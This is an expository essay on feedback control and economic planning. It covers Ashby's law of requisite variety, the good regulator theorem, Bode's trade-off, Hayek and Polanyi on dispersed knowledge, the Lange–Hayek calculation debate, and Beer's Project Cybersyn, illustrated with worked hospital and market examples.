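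Suppose that every month something adds between 0 and 7 weeks to a hospital's ten-week wait, with all eight delays equally likely. That is 3 bits of disturbance. The managers have four responses, which take off 0, 1, 2 or 3 weeks. If they use all four equally often, they have 2 bits of response, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the wait remains. They can reduce the uncertainty to exactly 1 bit by cancelling delays of up to 3 weeks and cutting every longer delay to 4 weeks. Patients then wait either ten or fourteen weeks, with equal probability.

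Now suppose that the managers cannot tell which response fits. They can narrow it down to two neighbouring ones (0 or 1 week, or 2 or 3 weeks), then toss a coin. H(R|D) is now 1 bit, and the limit rises to 2 bits. The hospital has as many responses as before, but they are much less effective. It does slightly worse than the limit, at 2.5 bits, with six possible waits between nine and fifteen weeks.

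Entropy is an odd measure of success, however, because it measures how scattered the outcomes are and ignores how far they lie from the target. The managers who knew which response to use could have cut every long delay by the full 3 weeks, giving waits of eleven to fourteen weeks in those months. No patient would have waited longer than before and many would have waited less, yet the entropy would have risen from 1 bit to 2. Conant and Ashby knew that entropy and the size of errors can diverge, but they preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl. For a government, then, the law limits how predictable outcomes can be more than how good they can be.

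Ashby thought the law would be most useful for large systems, where intuition gives little guidance. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. He can dictate even less in his orders, only 360,000 bits a day at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours. Ashby applied the same reasoning to Germany and said that Hitler's personal power to regulate it was that of one man, though he added that this claim would have to be tested in the future.

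### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst argues in *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991) that the law of requisite variety is only "a limited tautology". He says that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers.

A defender of the law could always explain contradictions like these afterwards, by enlarging K or counting the responses differently, but if K and the responses can be chosen this way, the law predicts nothing. A household thermostat, for example, looks like a contradiction because it has only two responses, on and off, yet copes with any number of cold nights, draughts and open windows. A defender can say that K is large, because many of these disturbances produce the same slow fall in temperature. A defender can also count sequences of responses, since the thermostat chooses again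 every few minutes and ten choices in a row allow 1,024 patterns of heating.

Ashby had already conceded much of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and is "trite in the simple cases", and compared it with the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. Such a truth is still useful when somebody measures its terms beforehand. For example, the general's signallers could not have carried ten million bits a day, however the war ended. Dewhurst's practical warning is sound, though. A hospital that keeps adding responses to match every kind of delay may overlook a cheap reserve of beds, which would absorb many delays without any decision.

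### Does a good governor need a model?

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper makes the stronger claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. If that were true in the ordinary sense of "model", governing without understanding would be impossible.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Suppose that in one particular state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes uses response A and sometimes response B, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by shifting a little probability towards whichever of the two outcomes is already more common overall, because this makes the distribution more lopsided. For example, a 60–40 split between two outcomes has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a 70–30 split has 0.88. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest entropy possible,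 so this is a contradiction. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing any outcome. Doing this for every state leaves the regulator with exactly one response to each.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from states of the system to actions. They acknowledged in the paper that the word "every" in their title is too strong, because other, needlessly complex optimal regulators may not be such mappings. The proof also covers only the best regulators, while most governors would be content with a good one. And the "model" may be just a list that pairs states with actions. If one action suits every state, a regulator that always takes that action counts as a model of the system. The hospital's rule for adding Saturday sessions is already such a mapping, although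 it ignores why the queue grew.

The proof also assumes that the system's states keep occurring with the same frequencies. Conant and Ashby point out that if the frequencies change slowly, the best mapping changes with them. This matters for governments because a rule that suited the last decade may not suit the next, and the theorem gives no method for finding a new one.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original proof does not establish what its title claims, and offer a replacement. They treat the agent and its environment as one combined system and mark some of its states as good, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, the combined system stays in good states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having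 beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. But the interpretation comes from the observer, and the beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for the many artificial agents that perform tasks without any apparent model. Their theorem covers more regulators than the original, but it gives no reason to think that a planner needs much understanding to regulate successfully.

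A more demanding result from control engineering is the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that regulates perfectly against a whole class of signals must contain a copy of whatever generates them. For constant disturbances, the copy is a running total, like the position of the householder's dial. To remove the error left by a steadily rising disturbance, she would need a second running total to pick up the rate of increase. For a yearly flu cycle, the controller needs something that also repeats every year, such as a month-by-month record of last year's corrections. In each case, feedback can find the size of the disturbance, but the governor needs to know its pattern.

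The internal model principle assumes that once the outcome is on target, the controller has no error to react to and must produce the right corrections by itself. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) points out that this assumption fails when noise keeps disturbing the outcome, because the controller then has to keep reacting. An internal model can remove the error caused by a regular winter peak, but it cannot reproduce a disturbance that has no pattern.

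### Smaller slow errors, larger fast ones

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found in the 1940s that feedback which reduces errors at some frequencies increases them at others. The householder's simple rule shows this even without extra delay. The table gives the size of the error caused by a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular cycle, as a multiple of what the error would be without correction.

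| Length of the cycle | kb = 0.5 | kb = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 periods | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 6 periods | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 12 periods | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 24 periods | 0.49 | 0.26 |

A hospital that corrects the whole error every month shrinks a disturbance with a two-year cycle to about a quarter of its size. But it doubles a disturbance that alternates from month to month, because each correction arrives just as the disturbance reverses. Correcting only half the error each month amplifies fast disturbances less, but it also shrinks slow ones less.

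Bode showed that no cleverer rule can avoid this trade-off. The logarithm of the multiplier, averaged over all frequencies, cannot be below zero, and for the rule in the table it is exactly zero. A better design can change the frequencies at which errors grow, or spread a small increase over many of them, but it cannot reduce errors at every frequency. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. If the system would be unstable without control, the average is above zero, so reducing errors at some frequencies increases them even more at others.

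The result assumes that the system is linear, that corrections take at least one period to work, and that the controller uses only the error. A hospital that also receives a warning of flu can reduce some errors without the same increase in others, because the warning contains information that is not yet in the waiting times. Without a warning, the trade-off may still be worthwhile. Patients may care more about a wait that drifts upwards for two years than about small jumps between months, although staff whose rotas change every month may disagree.

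### Harm that cannot be undone

Every calculation so far assumes that the system survives to receive the next correction. Ashby noted that feedback relies on harm that comes in degrees. A land animal passes through many stages of thirst before it dies, so it can suffer some thirst and still drink in time to survive. The early thirst provides the information it needs to avoid death. If the only states are normal and lethal, a system gets no such warning. Principia Cybernetica Web similarly notes that feedback can help a system to correct its mistakes "before it is destroyed".

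Suppose the outcome can stray only a certain distance from the target before the damage becomes permanent. A single shock larger than that distance then ends the process, however strongly the governor corrects errors. If such a shock has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year, the system has a 61 percent chance of surviving fifty years and a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred. Even if the governor had held the outcome almost perfectly steady in every earlier year, the records from those years would be little guide to the danger.

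Delay is more dangerous when an error grows by itself. Suppose an infection doubles every week, the reports are three weeks old, and the hospitals can treat 800 patients at once. When the reports show 100 patients, there are already 800. A health ministry that waits for the reports to show 200 will have 1,600 patients to treat. It has to act while the reported number is still small, and to know how small, it needs an estimate of how fast the infection spreads, which a rule that responds only to the reported number does not include.

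Some corrections can't be reversed as easily as turning back a thermostat dial. If a ministry closes a surgical unit because the queue is short, the surgeons may have taken jobs elsewhere by the time the queue grows again. The ministry would do better to use a lower gain for closures than for overtime, even though both change the number of operations. To choose the two gains, it needs to know which effects will last.

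Whether an error can be corrected also depends on whose outcome the governor measures. If a patient dies while waiting for an operation, feedback cannot reverse that loss, but it can still bring the average wait back to the ten-week target. The death may even speed this up, because it shortens the queue.

Anticipation can prevent losses of this kind, but somebody has to know what to anticipate. Ashby's example is a mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches, before the claws reach it. Natural selection produced that response over many generations in which cats caught the mice that ran too late. A population can therefore learn by trial and error from disasters that none of its members could survive. In the same way, a fatal fire in one hospital can lead the others to unlock their exits, as long as the same disaster has not destroyed them too.

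## What do planners not know, and can feedback make up for it?

The householder with the numbered dial didn't know how strong her heater was or how cold the night would get. Both are numbers, and she reached a setting that suited them by repeated correction, without ever learning either. Critics of central planning think that planners lack other kinds of knowledge. Some facts are too scattered or short-lived to collect, and some skills can't be written down. There are also things nobody will know until somebody tries them. Often only the people concerned know what they want.

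The best reply to the objection that planners know too little is that feedback can work without detailed knowledge. A thermostat works without any record of how thick the walls are or whether a window is open, so perhaps a government that watches outcomes can also do without the knowledge its planners lack. This argument is much stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others.

### Facts too scattered or short-lived to collect

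Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, criticized economists for explaining how markets settle down by assuming that everybody already knows everything relevant. He thought the central problem was the division of knowledge, or how people who each know a little can produce a result that seems to require one mind that knows it all. An economy is in equilibrium, in his sense, when people's plans are compatible. For example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses while buyers save up for them. If the brickmakers prepare for a thousand houses and the buyers can afford six hundred, somebody will have to change plans, whatever else happens.

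Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a board of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but people also act on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, some surplus stock or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. He argued that such facts cannot enter into statistics, because a statistician must combine things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may affect what should be done. For example, a hospital's monthly report might list three unused operating sessions without showing that one had no anaesthetist, another was in a theatre without X-ray equipment, and the third came free at noon because a patient had a fever.

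Steady totals can also mislead planners into thinking that little needs adjusting. Hayek noticed that economic totals vary much less than the details beneath them. He thought this was because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver, rather than because random changes cancel out. Similarly, a ministry may see a hospital's wait hold steady at ten weeks and conclude that the hospital needs little managing, even though its ward clerks make new arrangements every hour.

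By the time a report shows that a session came free at noon, the session has gone, and managers who respond to the report are correcting a disturbance that has already passed. But they can hold a department to a target waiting time and leave its clerks free to fill gaps as they appear. Used this way, feedback gives the people who hold scattered knowledge a reason to use it, provided they also have the discretion to act, but it doesn't replace that knowledge.

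The clerk still has a problem, because filling the noon session may take a nurse from another ward that needs her more. Hayek saw that leaving decisions to the "man on the spot" solves only part of the problem, since that person's decisions also have to fit with everybody else's. His solution was the price system. In his example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, so the price rises and users economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the effect spreads through the economy. Hardly anyone involved knows what started it, and Hayek thought it very significant that they don't need to know which of the two causes did. He compared producers who watch prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

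Hospital managers similarly need less knowledge when they respond to a growing queue by adding Saturday sessions without knowing why it grew. So perhaps a planning board could manage tin by ordinary feedback, cutting every firm's allocation whenever the national stock fell below its target. Suppose three firms use 100 tonnes each at a price of £10,000 a tonne, and supply then falls from 300 tonnes to 200.

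| User | What a tonne is worth to it | Use after an equal cut | Use after a price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | £30,000 | 67 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Can maker | £14,000 | 67 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Toy maker | £11,000 | 67 tonnes | None |

Either method brings use down to 200 tonnes. If the price is free to move, it rises to somewhere between £11,000 and £14,000, and the toy maker stops buying tin. The firms lose tin worth £1.1 million to them, compared with £1.83 million under the equal cut. The board measures only the stock, which is on target in both cases, so it can't tell that the equal cut costs the firms two-thirds more. The board could ask each firm what a tonne is worth to it, but every firm would have a reason to exaggerate.

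### One centre or many

Michael Polanyi, in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), added that there is a limit to how much a central authority can direct. A superior can supervise only a few subordinates closely, so a large organisation needs layers of managers, and people in different branches have to settle conflicts through somebody above them both. In an organisation with 625 workers under four levels of managers, each directing five people, four out of five conflicts would reach the director if any two workers were equally likely to need each other's cooperation. The director can reduce that share by grouping together the people who deal with one another most. That works in a hospital, but it is harder in a national economy, where a baker depends on strangers in dozens of trades.

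Polanyi's alternative was mutual adjustment among many centres. *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), a post on the Australian blog Club Troppo, reprints a passage in which he compares this to a mathematical method for problems too large to solve exactly. The method adjusts one centre at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through them repeatedly.

A hospital's laundry and canteen illustrate this. The laundry needs six workers, plus one for every two canteen workers, because it washes their uniforms. The canteen needs three, plus one for every two laundry workers, because it feeds them. Suppose the laundry ignores the canteen at first and starts with six workers, and each then adjusts its staff to the other's in turn.

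| Round | Laundry workers | Canteen workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

The departments get close to the exact answer, ten and eight, without anybody solving the equations. But this works only if the connection between them is fairly weak. If each department needed two extra workers for every one in the other, their numbers would grow without end.

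Polanyi's case against central direction is weaker in one respect now that computers solve enormous systems of equations by methods like this, which helps explain why interest in planning keeps reviving. But someone still has to supply the equations, which requires knowing, for example, that the laundry washes the canteen's uniforms. In an economy, that knowledge is scattered in just the way Hayek described.

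### Skills that nobody can write down

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, we can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. The political scientist James C. Scott made a related point in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical know-how people develop by working in a particular place, such as how to farm a certain valley or navigate a certain river. *Markets and Metis* (2024), a comparison of Scott with Hayek, quotes Scott's claim that any formally designed order is "parasitic" on the know-how of those who keep it running. Workers demonstrate this when they "work to rule", slowing or stopping work by doing exactly what the rulebook requires.

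*Markets and Metis* points out that most of the knowledge in Hayek's 1945 paper is knowledge people can put into words. The owner of a half-empty ship, for example, could easily tell someone about the spare space, but the news has to reach the right person before the ship sails. Faster communication can help with that, but it helps much less when a surgeon can't explain how she knows when to stop cutting.

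Yet a manager can use feedback on a skill without being able to describe it. A hospital can count complications and send more patients to the surgeons who have fewer, without ever writing down what those surgeons do differently. Hayek had read about such an arrangement in Ashby's account of how people pick up a pencil. In that account, the higher centres of the brain set only the goal and leave the movements to lower ones (Lewis 2016, *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*).

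Identifying skill from the figures may take a long time, though. Suppose that two surgeons each perform 100 similar operations a year, and that on average 2 percent of one surgeon's patients and 4 percent of the other's have complications. In roughly one year out of four, the worse surgeon will by chance have no more complications than the better one. If the better surgeon also takes the hardest cases, her figures may look worse for as long as she works there. A colleague who assisted her for a month would probably know that she is the better surgeon. A trainee also can't learn to operate from the figures. If the hospital drives out its best surgeons, it will see the loss in a rising complication rate, but that won't bring back the skill.

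Some philosophers would reject this way of describing skill. Patramanis (2026), in *Political philosophy and education politics*, a master's thesis that draws on Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, argues that Hayek's and Polanyi's tacit-knowledge argument is incoherent. One objection is that if a skill consisted of following rules that people know but cannot state, applying those rules would also take skill, and therefore more rules, without end. A cyclist's movements fit the laws of mechanics, but that doesn't mean she is following them.

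The objection may be right about what skill is, but the practical problem remains, because nobody can learn surgery from the manual alone. The objection may also apply less to Polanyi than to Hayek. According to Goodman, in *A Free Society*, Polanyi held that explicit rules themselves depend on practices of interpretation. Patramanis notes that socialists such as Hilary Wainwright have used tacit knowledge to argue for participatory democracy. If people on the spot know things they cannot report, that is a reason to give them some say, but it doesn't show that they should have it through a market.

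### Things nobody knows until somebody tries

Hayek later described competition as a way to discover facts that nobody would otherwise know, or at least use. In a 1968 essay that Lewis quotes, he says that competition is valuable only because its results are unpredictable. If a planner could predict which methods and products would succeed, letting rival firms try them would be wasteful.

A feedback loop can run for years without discovering a better option. A hospital that meets its target of a ten-week wait has no error to correct, and so no reason to try sending patients home on the day of their operation, even if this would cut the wait to six weeks. The homeostat's outer loop also does nothing while its essential variables stay within bounds. Hayek made a similar point in 1937. He argued that people carrying out a plan will necessarily learn whether the facts it depends on are as they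 expected, but need not learn any others. For example, a baker who sells all her white loaves every day may never learn that the town would have preferred rye. Hayek concluded that an economy may be in equilibrium only because some people have no chance of learning facts that would make them change their plans.

A competitor can upset this. If another baker opens across the street and sells rye bread, the first baker soon has unsold loaves. Somebody else's experiment has given her an error to correct.

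The biologist Garrett Hardin thought that this process depended on waste. In 1959, as Oliva recounts in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, Hardin compared markets to natural selection. Sellers go bankrupt if they set their price too high to attract customers or too low to cover their costs, so the survivors have found roughly the right price. An infinitely wise designer could set that price directly and prevent the bankruptcies, but no such designer exists.

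Discovery therefore needs feedback, because measured results show which attempts worked, but feedback doesn't supply the attempts. A government can get some by letting local health services try different methods. But it has to let some of these methods do worse than the standard one for a while, which is hard for a ministry that treats every departure from the target as an error to correct.

### What people want

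Hayek described the economic problem as making the best use of resources for ends whose relative importance only individuals know. Knowledge of what matters most to people is the hardest kind for feedback to replace, because planners can't tell from measuring the outcome whether the target suits anybody.

A hospital can meet its waiting-time target for two patients without serving either well. Suppose both waited ten weeks for a new hip. One is a farmer who would gladly have waited sixteen to get the harvest in, and the other would have travelled a hundred miles to be treated in three.

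The managers can find out more by giving patients a choice. If they offer several dates and hospitals, they can see from the bookings which ones patients prefer and adjust the timetable. This gives them feedback on what patients want as well as on outcomes, but only for the options on offer. For example, they can't learn from bookings that patients want evening appointments if none are offered.

Prices give people a similar choice over a much wider range of goods, but they reflect ability to pay as well as need. In the tin example, the solder maker kept all its tin because a tonne was worth £30,000 to it. That figure depends partly on how rich its customers are. If the solder goes into luxury cars and the toys go to poor children, the price rise still counts as the cheaper way to save tin, though many people would rather save it on the cars.

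### What the installer has to know

A thermostat needs no theory of the house, as defenders of feedback point out, but somebody had to know that temperature was the thing to measure, that the thermometer shouldn't hang beside the oven, and that a boiler could warm the rooms. This knowledge is easy to supply for households because the same few facts hold in nearly every house and change very slowly. A manufacturer can learn them once and sell thermostats to millions of people who never think about them.

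A ministry has no such manufacturer, so somebody must decide whether to measure how long patients wait, how many recover or how many never get onto the waiting list. The possible actions aren't obvious either. If officials think of the problem as a shortage of operating sessions, they may never consider paying physiotherapists to treat patients who don't need surgery. The hospital may then correct its errors perfectly with the actions available to it, but never use a better one.

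Scott's best-known example is scientific forestry in Germany, which *Markets and Metis* retells. State foresters wanted predictable revenue from timber, so they devised a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, to make the wood measurable, and gradually replaced mixed old forest with uniform trees in manageable rows. The early results were impressive. But the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the forest healthy because it looked like a nuisance. Productivity fell, and eventually whole forests died.

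Measuring timber eventually revealed the mistake, but trees take decades to grow. The figures looked good for most of a forester's career, and by the time they worsened, the old forest was no longer there to copy. A forester who had also tracked the soil might have seen trouble sooner, but only if he already suspected that the soil mattered.

Trial and error can only partly determine which variables a government should control. The homeostat searched for its own settings, but Ashby chose the variables it had to keep within bounds. In a society, a wrong choice of variable usually comes to light because somebody outside the feedback loop complains, such as a patient who never got onto the list or a villager who has noticed that the birds have gone. Whoever designed the figures left this information out. A government can correct its choice of measurements by listening to such people, but then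 it is relying on the scattered knowledge that feedback was supposed to let it do without.

### Hayek's own use of feedback

From 1968 Hayek described the market itself as a process of negative feedback, so he was not an opponent of feedback. Negative feedback is the engineers' term for feedback that reduces errors. When people get less for a product or a week's work than they expected, they change their plans, and these changes make different people's plans more compatible. A weaver who expected £500 for a roll of cloth and gets £400 may weave less or learn another trade.

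On this account, most expectations in a market turn out roughly right because some are constantly disappointed. Hayek concluded that undeserved misfortune is part of what he called the market's steering mechanism, so a government that fixes wages and prices to give people what they deserve destroys the information they need. This is a good argument against fixing the price of cloth, but a weaker one against helping the weaver, since a government can pay her while she retrains and leave the price alone.

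Historians disagree about how much of this came from cybernetics. Oliva thinks Hayek owed it a lot. In 1937 Hayek admitted that economists were still "pretty much in the dark" about how people's knowledge changes and under what conditions their plans come to agree. Oliva reads a 1976 passage by Hayek as the answer. The process is negative feedback, and it works as long as current prices give some indication of future ones, only a few facts change at a time, and prices pass on what some people have learned to others. Lewis counts twelve places where Hayek's postwar writing on economics and society mentions cybernetics or related ideas. He concludes that they put a "presentational gloss" on an account Hayek already had, except in the argument about social justice, where the idea of feedback helped Hayek connect his economics with his political philosophy.

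Lewis is more convincing on the economics. Hayek had used the engineer's dials in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) and the tin example in 1945, before Wiener published *Cybernetics*, and he said that economists had understood self-regulating systems two centuries before the cyberneticians. Oliva's case is stronger for psychology, since Lewis agrees that Hayek used feedback there to explain purposeful action.

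Wiener cited booms, slumps and wars as evidence that free markets do not regulate themselves, and Oliva quotes his verdict, "There is no homeostasis whatever". That was too sweeping, because a shortage of tin usually does lead people to use less of it. But feedback can also enlarge an error, and the economist Ulrich Witt has criticised Hayek for ignoring this. If buyers take a rise in house prices as a sign of further rises, they rush to buy and push prices up again. Hayek's condition that current prices should give some indication of future ones fails in such a boom, because buyers draw the wrong conclusion from them.

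Even where Hayek's account is right, it gives little support to a government that wants to steer by feedback alone. His market has no single target, and nobody compares the total outcome with one. Millions of people correct their own plans, using knowledge they never have to report. They do so under rules of property and contract that the price system doesn't create. Oliva notes that Hayek explained the origin of such rules by cultural evolution and never described that evolution as negative feedback. Hayek had learned from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy that feedback can maintain a system with a given structure but cannot explain how the structure changes.

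### Do prices preserve local knowledge or strip it away?

Scott shared Hayek's distrust of central planners but not his praise of markets. He wrote that a market "necessarily reduces quality to quantity via the price mechanism", and that large-scale capitalism standardises the world at least as much as the state does. On this view, a price is like the foresters' timber tables, because both record what matters for revenue and leave out the rest.

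Hayek would have accepted the description but not as a criticism, because he admired prices for passing on only "the most essential information". *Markets and Metis* replies that this takes for granted what counts as essential. Someone who buys eggs from a neighbour can see how she keeps her hens, and may pay extra because of it. A supermarket shopper sees a price and a label. The price leaves out how the hens lived, as well as the polluted water and resistant bacteria that farms can produce at other people's expense.

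The foresters imposed the simplifications in their timber table on the whole forest, but someone who thinks a price leaves out something important can often act on that belief. The shopper can go back to her neighbour, and a farmer who knows that his wet field suits willow can plant it without persuading an official. To this extent, prices let people use their local knowledge, which is most of what Hayek claimed for them.

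But markets don't protect that knowledge once it stops being profitable. *Markets and Metis* suggests that Hayek cared more about using knowledge than preserving it, and he said that competition exerts "a kind of impersonal compulsion" on people to change how they live. If a factory undercuts a village's potters, the price system has done what Hayek wanted, even though the potters' children will not learn to make pots.

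Scott also doubted that most people in a modern economy work in anything like Hayek's market. Many work for large firms, which plan internally and monitor their staff with figures much as a state does. Hayek thought that competition would punish firms that wasted their workers' knowledge. Scott answered that a firm may prefer a method its managers can control to one that produces more, and that large firms work hard to escape competition, often with help from the state. According to *Markets and Metis*, the real disagreement is about whether markets stay competitive, which is a question of fact. Hayek's argument is strong if they do, but if they don't, much of the economy consists of planners with the same blind spots as the foresters.

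Competition can also fail when every firm is small, if the harm a method does takes long enough to appear. Suppose a new way of farming raises yields for thirty years while it wears out the soil. Farmers who keep to the older method have higher costs and go out of business within ten years. Food prices will eventually rise as crops fail, but by then few people may remember how to farm the old way.

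## Can an economy be planned by trial, error and correction?

The Polish economist Oskar Lange defended socialism in 1936 and 1937 by arguing that if a market finds its prices by correcting errors, a planning board could perhaps do the same. He was answering the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who had argued in 1920 that a socialist state cannot plan rationally. A state that owns every mine and factory has no market in which to trade them, so it has no prices for judging whether a bridge is worth its steel. Lange agreed that planners need prices, but he thought a board could set them. His scheme is usually called market socialism (Econlib, *Oskar Ryszard Lange*).

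Friedman describes the procedure in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*. Households choose their purchases and jobs as they would in a market. The planning board announces a price for every good, and state-owned firms must produce until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board raises a good's price when people want more than the firms make, and lowers it when the firms make too much.

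Suppose the board sets the price of shoes. For every extra pound, households want 10,000 fewer pairs a month and factories make 15,000 more, but the board knows neither figure. It starts the price at £20 and adds £1 for every 50,000 pairs of shortage.

| Round | Price | Pairs wanted | Pairs made | Shortage | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 800,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | +£10 |
| 2 | £30 | 700,000 | 450,000 | 250,000 | +£5 |
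| 3 | £35 | 650,000 | 525,000 | 125,000 | +£2.50 |

Each round halves the shortage, and the price approaches £40, where households want 600,000 pairs and the factories make that many. The board is following the same rule as the householder adjusting the dial, with kb equal to 0.5. Lange wrote, in a passage reprinted by Quotewise, that the board could start with random prices. He expected it to need fewer rounds than a market because it would see the whole economy, while each private firm sees only part of it.

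### Hayek's reply to Lange

Hayek replied in 1940, in an essay reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948). One of his objections was that the board would be slow. If it revised its prices every quarter, the three rounds in the table would take nine months, and a cattle disease might double the cost of leather in the meantime. A shopkeeper can change a price the same afternoon. Hayek compared the board's firms to soldiers who may move only when headquarters tells them to, and only the exact distance ordered.

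He also doubted that the board could price goods in enough detail. With 20 sizes, 3 widths and 50 styles, "shoes" are 3,000 different goods. If the board sets one price for all of them, a shortage of large sizes and a surplus of small ones can cancel out, so the board sees no error to correct. Shipyards and many machinery makers work to order, so the board may never see the same product twice and would then have no chance to correct its price.

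Trial and error also depends on managers being honest, because only the manager of a factory knows what one more pair of shoes would cost to make. Suppose every manager overstates that cost by half, because producing less is easier. The board raises the price until the shortage disappears, but this now happens at £50 and 500,000 pairs instead of £40 and 600,000. With no shortage left, the board has no sign that the price is wrong. In a competitive market, somebody who could make shoes for less would have a reason to undercut the others.

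Hayek had raised a related problem in 1935. A state that owned all the capital would have to decide which managers to trust with it, and past results are a poor guide because good managers sometimes make heavy losses. Suppose a new process has an even chance of gaining £3 million or losing £1 million. Society would benefit from many such gambles, since each gains £1 million on average. But a manager who loses her job if the process fails, and gains little if it succeeds, will turn it down. Hayek feared that socialist managers would choose safe projects and leave new methods untried.

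Managers of large private companies also risk other people's money, so this objection applies to some extent to capitalism too. Hayek thought capitalism differed because losses move capital away from people who use it badly, without any official having to judge them. He argued that market socialism faced serious obstacles that nobody knew how to overcome, but he did not claim to have proved it impossible.

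### Lange's computer

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto calculated that finding the prices in an economy of 100 people and 700 goods would take 70,699 equations. Of these, 70,000 are for how much of each good each person gets, and 699 are for the prices, since one good can serve as money. Pareto thought people could solve such a system only by watching what the market did.

Lange had proposed trial and error as a way to avoid solving these equations. In an essay published after his death in 1965, he said that planners could now simply solve them on a computer. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". But a computer only makes the calculation faster. If the shoe managers overstate their costs by half, it will still arrive at the wrong figure of £50.

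Elsewhere in *The Computer and the Market*, Lange argued more convincingly that current prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, because investment changes what people want. Nobody demanded television sets before there was a television industry. Lange proposed that planners choose something to maximise, such as the growth of national income, list the limits on what the country can produce, and let a computer find the best plan. The calculation also gives a "shadow price" for every scarce resource. If one more tonne of steel would let the plan raise national income by £400, the shadow price of steel is £400. This is anticipatory control, and it needs a model of the whole economy, which trial and error was supposed to make unnecessary.

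### Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer, who ran the department of operations research and cybernetics at United Steel in England, was less interested in prices than in how to organise the people who run an economy. He started from Ashby's law of requisite variety. No head office has enough responses for all the disturbances in a whole economy, so Beer wanted people to deal with most of them where they arise.

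Beer called an organisation viable if it has some autonomy, reproduces itself and adapts to changes in its environment, according to Hancock's summary in *Spontaneity and Control* (2024). He modelled such organisations on the human nervous system and concluded that each needs five functions, which he numbered.

| System | What it does | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operations | Does the work the organisation exists for | The surgical, maternity and emergency departments |
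| 2. Coordination | Keeps the operating units from disrupting one another | A timetable that stops two departments from booking the same theatre |
| 3. Control | Divides money and staff among the units and checks their work | Managers who move nurses between departments and make spot checks |
| 4. Intelligence | Studies the outside world and prepares for the future | Planners who follow new surgical methods and the ageing of the town |
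| 5. Policy | Decides what the organisation is for, and settles conflicts between Systems 3 and 4 | The hospital's board |

The same structure repeats at every level. The surgical department is part of the hospital's System 1, but it also has its own five functions, including a timetable for its surgeons and somebody who thinks about next year. The hospital is itself one operating unit of a regional health service. At each level, the people in charge should interfere with the units below only as far as the whole requires.

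Systems 1 to 3 can run largely on feedback, but System 4 makes forecasts and System 5 sets the targets. Beer therefore agreed with the critics of pure feedback that it leaves out forecasting and target-setting. His model is a good checklist, but it is hard to test because anyone who looks for the five functions in an organisation that has survived will probably find them.

### Project Cybersyn

Chile gave Beer the chance to try the model on an economy. Salvador Allende's socialist government, elected in 1970, was taking over large firms faster than it could find people to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, asked Beer for help, and Beer arrived that November. When Beer explained the five systems to Allende, he was about to say that System 5 was the president, but Allende spoke first and said, "At last, the people." The systems philosopher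 Werner Ulrich later questioned whether the project gave the people that role.

Project Cybersyn had a telex network, a statistical program called Cyberstride, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room. Engineers drew a flow chart of each factory and picked about ten figures to watch, such as output, stocks of raw material and absenteeism. The factory sent these figures by telex every day to Santiago, where staff entered them into a mainframe computer.

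The program compared ratios instead of tonnes or metres, so it could treat cement and cloth alike. Suppose a mill makes 600 rolls of cloth a day, but could make 800 with its present machines and 1,000 if someone removed its bottlenecks. Beer called 600/800 the mill's productivity, 800/1,000 its latency and 600/1,000 its performance. Raising the productivity from 0.75 is the manager's job, while raising the latency from 0.8 may require investment.

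Cyberstride then estimated whether a change in a ratio was chance, a brief jump, a lasting shift or the start of a trend. This was meant to keep managers from reacting to shocks that would soon pass. If the change looked serious, the mill's manager got an alert, which Beer called "algedonic", from the Greek for pain and pleasure. The alert went higher only if the manager failed to fix the problem within a set time. It went first to the committee for the textile sector, then to the branch of industry above it, and finally to the development corporation.

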